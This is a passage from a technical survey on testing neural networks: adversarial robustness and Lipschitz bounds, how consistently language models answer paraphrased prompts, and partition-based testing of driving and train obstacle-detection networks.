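Other experiments contradict the idea that networks are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding every linear piece a network uses along a line through its input space. The original images and their adversarial versions lay in different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more borders between pieces than random directions did. The paper argues that this refutes the linear explanation.

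It does refute the literal assumption that the network is linear around each picture. But a count of borders is a crude measure of curvature, as Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. The curvature along a path depends on how much the slope changes at each border, and a count gives slight and sharp bends the same weight. The linear account can still hold when there are many slight bends, provided the slopes point in roughly the same direction.

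Training methods offer another test. If excessive linearity caused the failures, making a network more linear around its training pictures should not reduce them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured steepness as the largest ratio of output change to input change that a search found around each test picture, averaged over all the test pictures.

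| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Measured steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| encourages local linearity | 91.4% | 22.1% | 95 |
| penalises steep slopes | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

Encouraging local linearity improved robustness considerably and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, so curvature probably contributes to the problem. But the method also made the network much less steep, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Steepness doesn't explain everything either. The network with penalised slopes was only slightly steeper than the adversarially trained one but half as accurate under attack. A label stays the same under a change to the input only if the margin is large enough for the steepness, and a less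 steep network may also have smaller margins.

### Average steepness

Researchers measure steepness directly with the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input. Novak and colleagues summed the squares of its entries and took the square root. For small random noise, the expected squared change in the output is approximately the square of this number times the variance of the noise in each input. The number therefore measures average sensitivity and may not reveal a single direction in which the output changes unusually fast.

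Novak and colleagues measured the sensitivity of a trained digit classifier along an ellipse that passed through three training images with different labels. Sensitivity dropped sharply near each image and rose in between. Along random ellipses, far from any digit, it stayed roughly constant. Networks are therefore smoother near their training data, which helps a tester whose inputs resemble the training set. Part of the drop may reflect the network's confidence, because the sensitivity measured was that of the output probabilities, which barely change once they are near 0 or 1. Confidence cannot explain why the number of borders between the network's linear pieces also fell near the images.

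Among 2,160 networks that labelled every CIFAR-10 training picture correctly, those with lower average sensitivity tended to classify new pictures more accurately. The relationship was weaker for individual pictures, and some misclassified pictures had a sensitivity many orders of magnitude below that of correctly classified ones. A tester therefore can't take low sensitivity at an input as a sign that the network has labelled it correctly.

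### Worst-case steepness

A tester needs the Lipschitz constant to give guarantees. Computing it exactly is NP-hard and, in practice, infeasible for large networks, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) bounds it from below and above. The lower bound is the greatest steepness found at any of the images checked. The upper bound is the product of the maximum stretching factors of all the layers.

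They also computed both bounds for a classifier with two inputs, where a million sample points could cover the input space densely. The lower bound was 135.8, the upper bound was 389.1, and the dense sample gave 144.2. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

The product is so large because it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely true. Overestimating by a factor of 6.3 at each of 50 layers would produce the whole gap. The safe radius around a test is inversely proportional to the constant, so a proof that used this upper bound would give a radius about 10⁴⁰ times smaller than the radius calculated from the lower bound.

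Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is closer to the truth. They blended the 1,000 ImageNet pictures where a smaller network was steepest and measured its steepness at a million of these mixtures. The values increased by less than a factor of two. This is persuasive evidence about typical steepness, but a tester can't use it as a guarantee, because a narrow spike could lie between the samples, as in Hamlet's lever example. The enormous upper bound is poor evidence that the network is rough, because it mostly reflects how crude the calculation is.

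Newer methods narrow the gap but need more computation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, reports that sampling is fast but certifies nothing, while exact methods for ReLU networks on bounded regions take far more computation. LipSDP often gives tight upper bounds but requires heavy computation for deep networks. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a faster method called ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends it to small input regions, where many units can take only a limited range of values and the bound can be lower.

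Even the exact global constant could mislead a tester, because steepness does harm only when it is close to inputs that matter. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two training points with different labels and a classifier that switches abruptly halfway between them. The function is infinitely steep at the switch, but the switch is as far as possible from both points. The classifier in Khromov and Singh's two-input example was also steepest near the border between labels.

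### Room for a smooth classifier

If pictures with different labels were almost identical, every accurate classifier would have to change abruptly between them. Yang and colleagues measured how far apart differently labelled pictures are in four image collections, using the largest change in any single pixel value as the distance. The table compares half the smallest distance between differently labelled training pictures with the size of a typical attack.

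| Collection | Half the smallest distance | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| part of ImageNet | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Half the distance always exceeds the attack, once one leaves out a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

Yang and colleagues then prove that such separation allows a classifier to be both accurate and smooth. Suppose pictures with different labels are always at least 2r apart. The classifier computes the distance from the input to the nearest picture with each label and picks the label with the smallest distance. If an attacker moves a picture by less than r, it is still within r of the original and more than r from every picture with a different label, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Moving the input changes each distance by at most the amount moved, so dividing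 the distances by r gives smooth scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

The proof assumes that the classifier is built from every possible picture with each label, including pictures nobody has taken. If the classifier has only a training set, the proof guarantees correct labels around the stored pictures but little about new ones. The networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labeled about 93% of its training pictures under attack but only 44% of new ones. The data did not force the network to be rough, but training had not made it smooth around new pictures, where a tester would need it to be.

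### The cost of fitting smoothly

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, suggest that many networks are too small to be smooth. Suppose a model with p adjustable numbers, called parameters, fits n training examples with d inputs each. Under certain assumptions, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

If the model has one parameter per example and d is 784, this is 28. Bringing it down to about 1 takes roughly 784 parameters per example, about as many numbers as are needed to store the training set.

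The proof considers one function at a time. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function is unlikely to match random labels, and the probability that it matches n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). If the model can represent N different functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most

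N · exp(−nd/L²)

A good fit is therefore implausible unless L² is at least about nd/ln N. For a model with p parameters, ln N is roughly p, which gives the formula.

Bubeck and Sellke apply this law to real images in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST, they replace the 784 pixel dimensions with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, because digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Under the law, a robust MNIST network then needs 1 million to 10 million parameters, while earlier experiments had achieved good robustness with 200,000 to 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robustly trained networks of the time had.

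Khromov and Singh's measurements fit the general idea. As they trained wider networks on CIFAR-100, both Lipschitz bounds rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training images, then fell. But increasing a model's size isn't always enough to make it robust. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites work on one simple type of model that remains non-robust however large it becomes.

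The law also assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the model fits part of it. With clean labels, or if training stops early enough, the law does not apply, so it does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem. The inputs must also come from a distribution on which smooth functions are nearly constant. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops that condition, but d then disappears from the formula, leaving √(n/p). Peter proves a version for a wider range of distributions than the original. For models with many more parameters than examples, its guarantee weakens to about n√d/p, so with 784 inputs this version requires only about 28 parameters per example. Nobody knows which of these conditions photographs satisfy.

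### When learning smoothly is impossible

Some theorems rule out robustness for particular kinds of data. Tsipras and colleagues give an example in which every highly accurate classifier is easy to attack. One input nearly always reveals the label, while the others carry weak, noisy evidence. The attacker may shift each weak input by at least the distance between its averages for the two labels, which is enough to make the evidence favor the wrong label. Yang and colleagues reply that typical attacks on images are much smaller than the distance between images with different labels, so the example does not describe the usual benchmarks.

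A robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to find from the available examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of training examples, there is a family of two-label problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple method can learn a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy on these problems, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family, barely better than guessing. The sign of a single input gives the label. An attacker must be able to flip that sign, since otherwise the simple rule would also be robust.

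The problems in the theorem are chosen after the number of examples is fixed, so it does not show that more data could never help with a given problem. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates, in a simpler setting, why robustness can require more data. Many straight borders may separate two groups of points, but only one leaves the widest gap on both sides. To find it, the learner needs examples near the edges of the groups, and the number required grows with the number of input features. Learning an accurate classifier does not require these examples. These results make it plausible that ordinary training finds accurate but fragile classifiers, though they do not establish that it must do so on photographs.

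### What nonlinearity costs a tester

"Highly nonlinear" is therefore a poor description of the cause. Linear classifiers fail in the same way, and trained networks have far fewer linear pieces along a line or in a plane than their depth would allow. The steepness of the scores relative to the margin matters most. Curvature seems to worsen the problem, but the experiments so far do not show by how much.

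The description is more accurate about the difficulty of testing. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the absolute values of the weights add up to 100. If an input scores 0.5 above the border, its label holds for any change of less than 0.5/100 = 0.005 per input, and the signs of the weights show which larger change would flip it. The classifier is fragile, but a tester who knows its weights can calculate how large a change each passing test covers. In a deep network, the slope at the tested input is guaranteed only within the current linear piece, which may be smaller than one brightness step. To cover the rest of the ball, the tester has to bound the slopes of all the other pieces in it, and for ResNet50 the bound that takes the least compute may be too large by a factor of 10⁴⁰.

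## Do language models behave uniformly across prompts that mean the same?

A small enough change in pixel values rarely alters what a picture shows, so testers of image classifiers can use distance as a first guide to which inputs should get the same output. Distance between texts is a poor guide to whether they mean the same. In the bus fare example, "What does a passenger aged 15 pay?" and "What does a passenger aged 16 pay?" differ in one character, but the correct answer rises from 2 to 4 euros. "How much is a ticket for someone who is fifteen?" has the same answer as the first question, though they share almost no words.

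A language model is a neural network that continues a text, called the prompt, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one and adds it to the text. For such a model, the natural subdomain is a set of prompts that mean the same thing and require the same answer.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers, and each question represents a set of prompts that mean the same. A score of 94% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, covers one wording of each problem. Extending that score to other wordings requires a uniformity hypothesis for every problem, which is the assumption that the model behaves the same way on all wordings of that problem.

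Nobody can list every prompt that means the same as a given one, so researchers write rules for which prompts count. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts any change that preserves the expected answer and the information needed to find it, including typos and added irrelevant sentences.

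### Formatting in older models

The safest way to vary a prompt without changing its meaning is to change only its formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats by varying capitalization, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. They tested several models of the time, including three sizes of LLaMA-2, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

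The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was 76 points. GPT-3.5, tested on up to 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The spread persisted in larger models, with extra worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions.

### A faulty oracle

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. A common method for multiple-choice questions takes the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Other methods search the model's text for an answer in a fixed form. Both can mark a correct answer wrong if a new template leads the model to express it differently. Bernot and colleagues met a similar problem when comparing stacks. Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked option probabilities, so the criticism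 applies to their figures.

Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers with the usual rigid methods and again with a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Rigid scoring did as well as the judging model on a mathematics benchmark where the scoring program could recognise equivalent formulas, so the problem was crude matching.

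This is strong evidence against the largest spreads reported in earlier work. It doesn't show that models behave uniformly, though, because an average score can stay stable while the questions a model gets right change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. They count this as support for their view, but the other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%.

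### Three reasons for a different answer

Even with perfect scoring, a different answer may not be caused by the different wording. Language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A tester can remove this randomness by using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token.

Rounding can still change the result. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests a server processes together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified the dependence on the number of requests as a primary reason most online models give varying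 answers.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, in the 16-bit format BF16, but did not vary in a 32-bit format. In one example, the model gave "know" a 50% probability as the next token and "have" 44%. In another run of the same example, "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two answers differed from that token onward. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware also changes the output.

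The remaining reason is true dependence on wording. Let p_w be the probability that a model passes when it receives wording w, over repeated runs. If a tester draws a wording at random and runs it once, the variance of the result for that question is

average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w

The first term comes from sampling and rounding, which violate a separate condition of testing theory, that the program be deterministic. If a model passes each of two wordings 80% of the time, single runs of the two will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, even though the wording has no effect. Only the second term measures a failure of uniformity across inputs, because it is zero exactly when every wording has the same chance of success.

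Separating the effect of wording from random variation between runs requires several runs of each wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) similarly separates variation in the answers to one question from variation between questions, and notes that averaging over runs reduces only the first. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gives a clear example of answers that depend on wording. Models ranked twenty genes from the same data under each of two similar prompts. Some models returned very stable lists when a prompt was repeated, but their lists for the two prompts had few genes in common.

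### Rewording in newer models

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics. A language model paraphrased each question, and the team discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. People compared about 1,250 pairs of originals and paraphrases, and agreed that the two questions meant exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of the pairs. All models used deterministic decoding.

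The table gives results for GSM8K and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. "Conflict" is the share of questions for which different wordings led to different results.

| Model | GSM8K: original wording | GSM8K: average over wordings | GSM8K: conflict | TruthfulQA: original wording | TruthfulQA: average over wordings | TruthfulQA: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
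| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 62.7% | 58.3% | 47.6% | 20.4% | 21.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.2% | 87.0% | 20.8% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 94.2% | 88.9% | 16.5% | 65.2% | 61.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |

Rewording prompts moves average scores by a few points but changes the results on many individual questions. In an extreme case, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and by majority vote over all wordings. The two sets of results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

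On GSM8K, all 13 models scored higher on the published wording than on average across wordings with the same meaning, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The models may have seen the published wording in training, or the paraphrases may be slightly harder to read.

These conflict rates probably overstate the dependence on wording. The factual benchmarks also count a switch from a wrong answer to no answer as a conflict. Some paraphrases are also faulty. If 5% were, about 23% of questions with five paraphrases would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged. Rounding error may explain some of the remaining conflicts, since deterministic decoding doesn't remove it.

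Romanou and colleagues tried a wider range of harmless changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The next table shows the accuracy lost under the worst variant of each kind of change, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
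| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

They also split the variance in the results into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to the same question switching between pass and fail. The second part was more than a quarter of the variance for the two commercial models and about half for most of the others. Because they ran each prompt once, this part includes run-to-run variation, so they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt changes.

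Paraphrasing the prompts did surprisingly little harm to most of these models' performance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to answer because they standardise the language. If so, studies that rely on such paraphrases underestimate how much performance suffers when people write the prompts.

### Option order and irrelevant details

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question keeps every word, and no one has to judge whether the two versions mean the same. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that in 2023 Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% between orders, and conjectured that the gaps arise when a model is unsure between its top choices.

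Newer models can do much better, at least on easy tasks. *Maya a1* (2026) tested a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on three small classification sets, rotating the options through every position. The answer changed on 0% to 2.4% of the items, but the sets were easy for the model, which was at least 96.6% accurate on each. On other tasks, option order can change more of the answers while barely changing the average. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the model could decline to answer questions about social bias by choosing an "unknown" option. Keeping the options in one fixed order shifted its overall rate of declining by only 0.21 points, yet rotating them made the model switch between answering and declining on 7.8% of the questions. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that position bias in judging answers about videos was smaller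 in leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol but did not disappear.

Irrelevant details hurt small models more. *DAGGER* (2026) added them to mathematics problems in Bangla. One 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, and models trained to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added distractions to simple questions, such as a sentence giving the probability that a cat and a dog have certain weights. A small reasoning model gave the distracting words far more weight in its internal computation when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. A prompt with such distractions requires the same answer as the original, though one may doubt that it belongs in the same set, since a reader could take the extra numbers as a hint.

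### Are newer models more uniform?

Within recent model families, larger models seem to respond more consistently to different wordings of a prompt. Faghih and colleagues found this in the Qwen3 series, where letting a model reason at length before answering improved consistency further. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found lower sensitivity in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and with prompts that include worked examples. However, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the largest chat model in the older LLaMA-2 family.

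The best results come from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku used three styles of instruction: a bare question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and a demand for the letter alone. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively. It got at most 1.2 + 1.4 + 1.4 = 4.0% of the questions right under one style and wrong under another, because each such question involves at least one error. Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference to accuracy either.

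A 7-billion-parameter model in the same study had equally steady average accuracy, between 56.6% and 57.9%. For that model the same sum exceeds 100%, so the averages put no limit on how many questions were mixed. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee near-uniform behavior unless the accuracy is also high.

Sensitivity has fallen most clearly on tasks that the newest models almost always get right. *Bits or permutations?* cites a 2026 study by Tamba, which tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Step-by-step reasoning does not fully protect a model on harder or messier prompts either. Romanou and colleagues found that it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under the most damaging word-level changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

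### Agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or changing a booking. An early misreading can affect everything that follows. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out household tasks in a simulated home described in text. They made 6,554 paraphrases of 29 types from 226 instructions. Success rates were 21% to 52% lower, in relative terms, on the paraphrases than on the original instructions. The agent that did best on the originals, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 95.8% to 61.8%.

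Most of the drop in performance came from synonyms for objects, such as "novel" for "book". When Kim and colleagues gave the specially trained 7-billion-parameter models a full list of objects, the models matched nearly 80% of the synonyms correctly, but they typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that used them. During a task, an agent that sees a book can't tell whether there is also an object labelled "novel" in a drawer it hasn't opened. The largest model in the study had 24 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for leading systems.

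In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that many language models still did worse on paraphrased prompts, although the newest models were modestly more robust to rewording than older ones. They tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks from a general assistant benchmark and a simulated airline service desk. They ran each task five times with the same prompt and also with five paraphrases.

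Their measure divides average accuracy on the paraphrases by average accuracy on the original prompts. An agent that solved half of the tasks in their original wording and only the other half when paraphrased would get a perfect score, so the measure can miss failures of uniformity. The agents also often succeeded on one run and failed on the next with an identical prompt. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that agents that chose the same tools in the same order on every run were right in 90% of cases, compared with 61% for the least consistent agents.

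### One wording or five

Suppose a benchmark tests one wording of each of 100 questions, and a model always gives the same result for the same wording. If the model passes all 100, it scores 100%, even if it would fail 10% of all the other wordings.

If a model fails each of 100 questions on a tenth of its wordings, testing one random wording of each question would give an expected score of 90%. The probability of a perfect score would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A perfect score therefore suggests that the tested wordings are unrepresentative, perhaps because a developer adjusted the prompts until they worked or because the questions appeared in the model's training data.

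Now the tester draws five new wordings for each question, independently and at random. About 50 of the 500 new tests fail, which corrects the average pass rate to 90%. The tests also help locate the failures, which can occur in very different places.

| Where the failing wordings are | Score on the tested wordings | Expected failures in 500 new tests | Questions expected to fail at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
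| a tenth of the wordings of every question | 100% | 50 | 41 |
| half the wordings of 20 questions | 100% | 50 | 19 |
| all the other wordings of 10 questions | 100% | 50 | 10 |

In the first row, a question passes all five new tests with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the model appears to behave uniformly on about 59 questions, although it does so on none of them. Five passes on a question only rule out a failure rate above 45%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 29 passing wordings per question, or 2,900 tests instead of the original 100. Those wordings also have to come from the prompts that users would write, and a language model's paraphrases may be a poor sample of them.

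## What happens when testers partition a network's input space?

When testers find both passes and failures in one subdomain, they can repair the system or redraw the subdomain. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) presents a testing method for driving functions based on this choice.

### Believed equivalence

The tester begins with categories, such as the time of day (day or night) and the vehicle ahead (present or absent). Every input has exactly one value in each category, and inputs with the same values form a subdomain. An evaluation function, evl, then gives each test a result, for example whether the network f was right. The network shows "believed equivalence" if, for any two tests x and y that someone has run,

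x and y have the same value in every category ⇒ evl(x, f(x)) = evl(y, f(y))

This is weaker than the uniformity hypothesis because it covers only the tests run so far. A subdomain with one test or none satisfies it automatically.

Suppose a detector has found the vehicle ahead in every daytime test but misses a white truck in heavy snow. If the engineers decide the network is wrong, they change it until the test results agree again. If they decide it works as intended, they conclude that the subdomain was too coarse and split it. They can divide an existing value (white vehicles and others) or add a category (snow or no snow). Cheng and Yan use the truck as an example of a split, although a missed truck looks more like a reason to repair the network.

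Cheng and Yan prove that a tester can always remove the conflict by adding a category that separates the new test from all the earlier ones. For example, a tester could excuse the fare program's mistake at age 65 by adding the category "exactly 65". The partition would then correctly record which tests agreed, but that agreement would not be evidence that the program is right.

Fifty categories of two values each give 2⁵⁰ subdomains, or about 10¹⁵, so Cheng and Yan settle for combinatorial coverage. Pairwise coverage of these categories takes at most 4,900 tests, and splitting one value in two adds at most 98 pairs to cover.

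### Where to cut

If the inputs are numbers, each input can be treated as a category whose values are intervals, so a split is made by choosing a threshold. Many thresholds can separate two conflicting tests, but a poor choice may leave a subdomain that contains little more than one point. Cheng and Yan therefore keep the threshold a minimum distance from every test. They also look for the largest perturbation ball around the new test in which the result stays the same, so that the new subdomain has some local robustness.

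For a ReLU network with bounded inputs and a linear evaluation function, mixed-integer linear programming can find the best cut exactly, using whole-number variables to record which units are on. This takes too long for large networks, so Cheng and Yan also offer a shortcut. They move in fixed steps from the new test towards each of its nearest neighbours among the earlier tests until the result changes, then place the cut at the shortest distance found. This checks only a few lines through the ball, and even on those it can miss a narrow failure between steps.

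### Two driving controllers

Cheng and Yan tried the method on two small networks trained on data from driving controllers that the software company MathWorks had published. One network chooses a steering angle to keep a car in its lane, using six inputs such as sideways speed and the previous steering angle, and was 99.8% accurate. The other controls acceleration behind another car and was 98.0% accurate. Only three of its inputs varied: the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. Each input started as a single interval, and the last column shows the product of the interval counts.

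| Network | Tests seen | Intervals for each input | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| lane keeping | 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 |
| lane keeping | 10,000 | 31, 17, 13, 11, 6, 2 | 904,332 |
| lane keeping | 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11,689,920 |
| cruise control | 1,000 | 221, 27, 1 | 5,967 |
| cruise control | 10,000 | 307, 70, 5 | 107,450 |

A network with six inputs and almost perfect accuracy thus ended up with about 11.7 million subdomains. The experiment doesn't support treating this number as a measure of how erratic neural networks are.

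The main problem is the evaluation function. Cheng and Yan divided the steering angle into five categories, from strong left to strong right, and split a subdomain when two of its tests fell into different categories, regardless of whether either answer was right. Even an ideal controller would cause splits, because it has to steer left in some situations and right in others. The definition allows an evaluation function based on correctness, and the vehicle detection example uses one, but the two experiments did not.

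The shape of the cuts further increases the number of regions. An ideal controller might take two inputs between 0 and 1 and steer left when their sum exceeds 1 and right otherwise, so that a diagonal line separates the two answers. If the tester may only cut each input into intervals, ten equal intervals per input give 100 squares, ten of which contain both answers. A hundred intervals per input give 10,000 squares, and 100 of them still contain both. Some squares will contain both answers however finely the tester cuts, even though the controller is perfect and its rule is simple.

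Each cut also runs through the whole input space, including places where no tests disagreed. After 80,000 tests, one more cut in the lane-keeping network's first input would add 285,120 subdomains. The number of combinations also depends on the order in which the program tries to cut the inputs. When Cheng and Yan reversed that order, the first 1,000 tests produced 1, 3, 9, 12, 16 and 3 intervals across the six inputs, or 15,552 combinations instead of 50,960.

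The number of lane-keeping cuts grew slowly after 40,000 tests, which Cheng and Yan attribute to most new tests being consistent with earlier ones. But a test also counts as consistent if it lands in an empty subdomain, and 80,000 tests can occupy at most 0.7% of the 11.7 million subdomains. The slowdown may be partly due to new tests landing where there was no earlier test to contradict.

### Subdomains from inside the network

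Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the subdomains from the network itself. Their example is a network that looks for obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. It gives a score to each type of obstacle and one to "no obstacle". For a picture x with scores p₁, …, p_k, they define for each type j

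Λⱼ(x) = max(0, p₁ − pⱼ) + … + max(0, p_k − pⱼ)

This sum is zero exactly when no other score exceeds pⱼ, which means that the network reports an obstacle of type j.

Two pictures belong to the same subdomain if a path of gradual changes connects them and the value of this function stays constant along it. Such a path is called a null curve. To follow one, a program calculates the gradient, the direction in which the function rises fastest, and moves at right angles to it. Where the gradient is zero, the program may move in any direction. The pictures that the network labels as one type of obstacle may form several regions with no null curve between them, and each region is then a separate subdomain.

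Each region is defined so that the network gives every picture in it the same obstacle label. If all of those pictures do show that type of obstacle, the region is homogeneous. The dangerous mistakes occur on pictures of obstacles that fall outside every region, because the network classifies the track in them as clear.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, describe an early version of the statistical test for such mistakes. It uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon. Each randomly drawn picture of an obstacle is a packet, and the region it falls into is the coupon. If the regions have probabilities p₁, …, p_ℓ, the expected number of pictures needed to hit all of them is

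E = ∫₀^∞ ( 1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × … × (1 − e^(−p_ℓx)) ) dx

For ten equally likely regions, this is about 29. The tester then supposes that the network always misses one more kind of obstacle, which has probability u, and multiplies the other probabilities by 1 − u so that they all still sum to 1. The tester calculates how many pictures would almost certainly include every region and the missed kind, and draws that many. If the network misses no obstacle in them, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude, with the chosen confidence, that the list of regions is complete. Peleska and colleagues extend the approach to estimate the remaining error probability, with an upper confidence limit.

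Gleirscher and colleagues introduced their test because plain random testing takes too many pictures when the error probability is very small. Their test does not seem to avoid this problem, because its sample must include the missed kind of obstacle as well as every region, and drawing the missed kind is no easier than in random testing. By the 3/N rule, ruling out a missed kind with u = 0.001 takes about 3,000 pictures, however many regions the network has. The network may still miss rarer obstacles, so "complete" is too strong.

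The regions may still help testers show that their tests have covered the network thoroughly. Peleska and colleagues argue that this requires taking the network's internal structure into account, and a sample that reaches every known region is at least varied with respect to that structure.

Gleirscher and colleagues also recommend robustness as a practical precondition for their method. They advise testers to verify first that the network is free of adversarial examples, since too many missed obstacles would mean retraining the network and repeating the tests. Ordinary image classifiers fail this condition because they have adversarial examples near almost every image.

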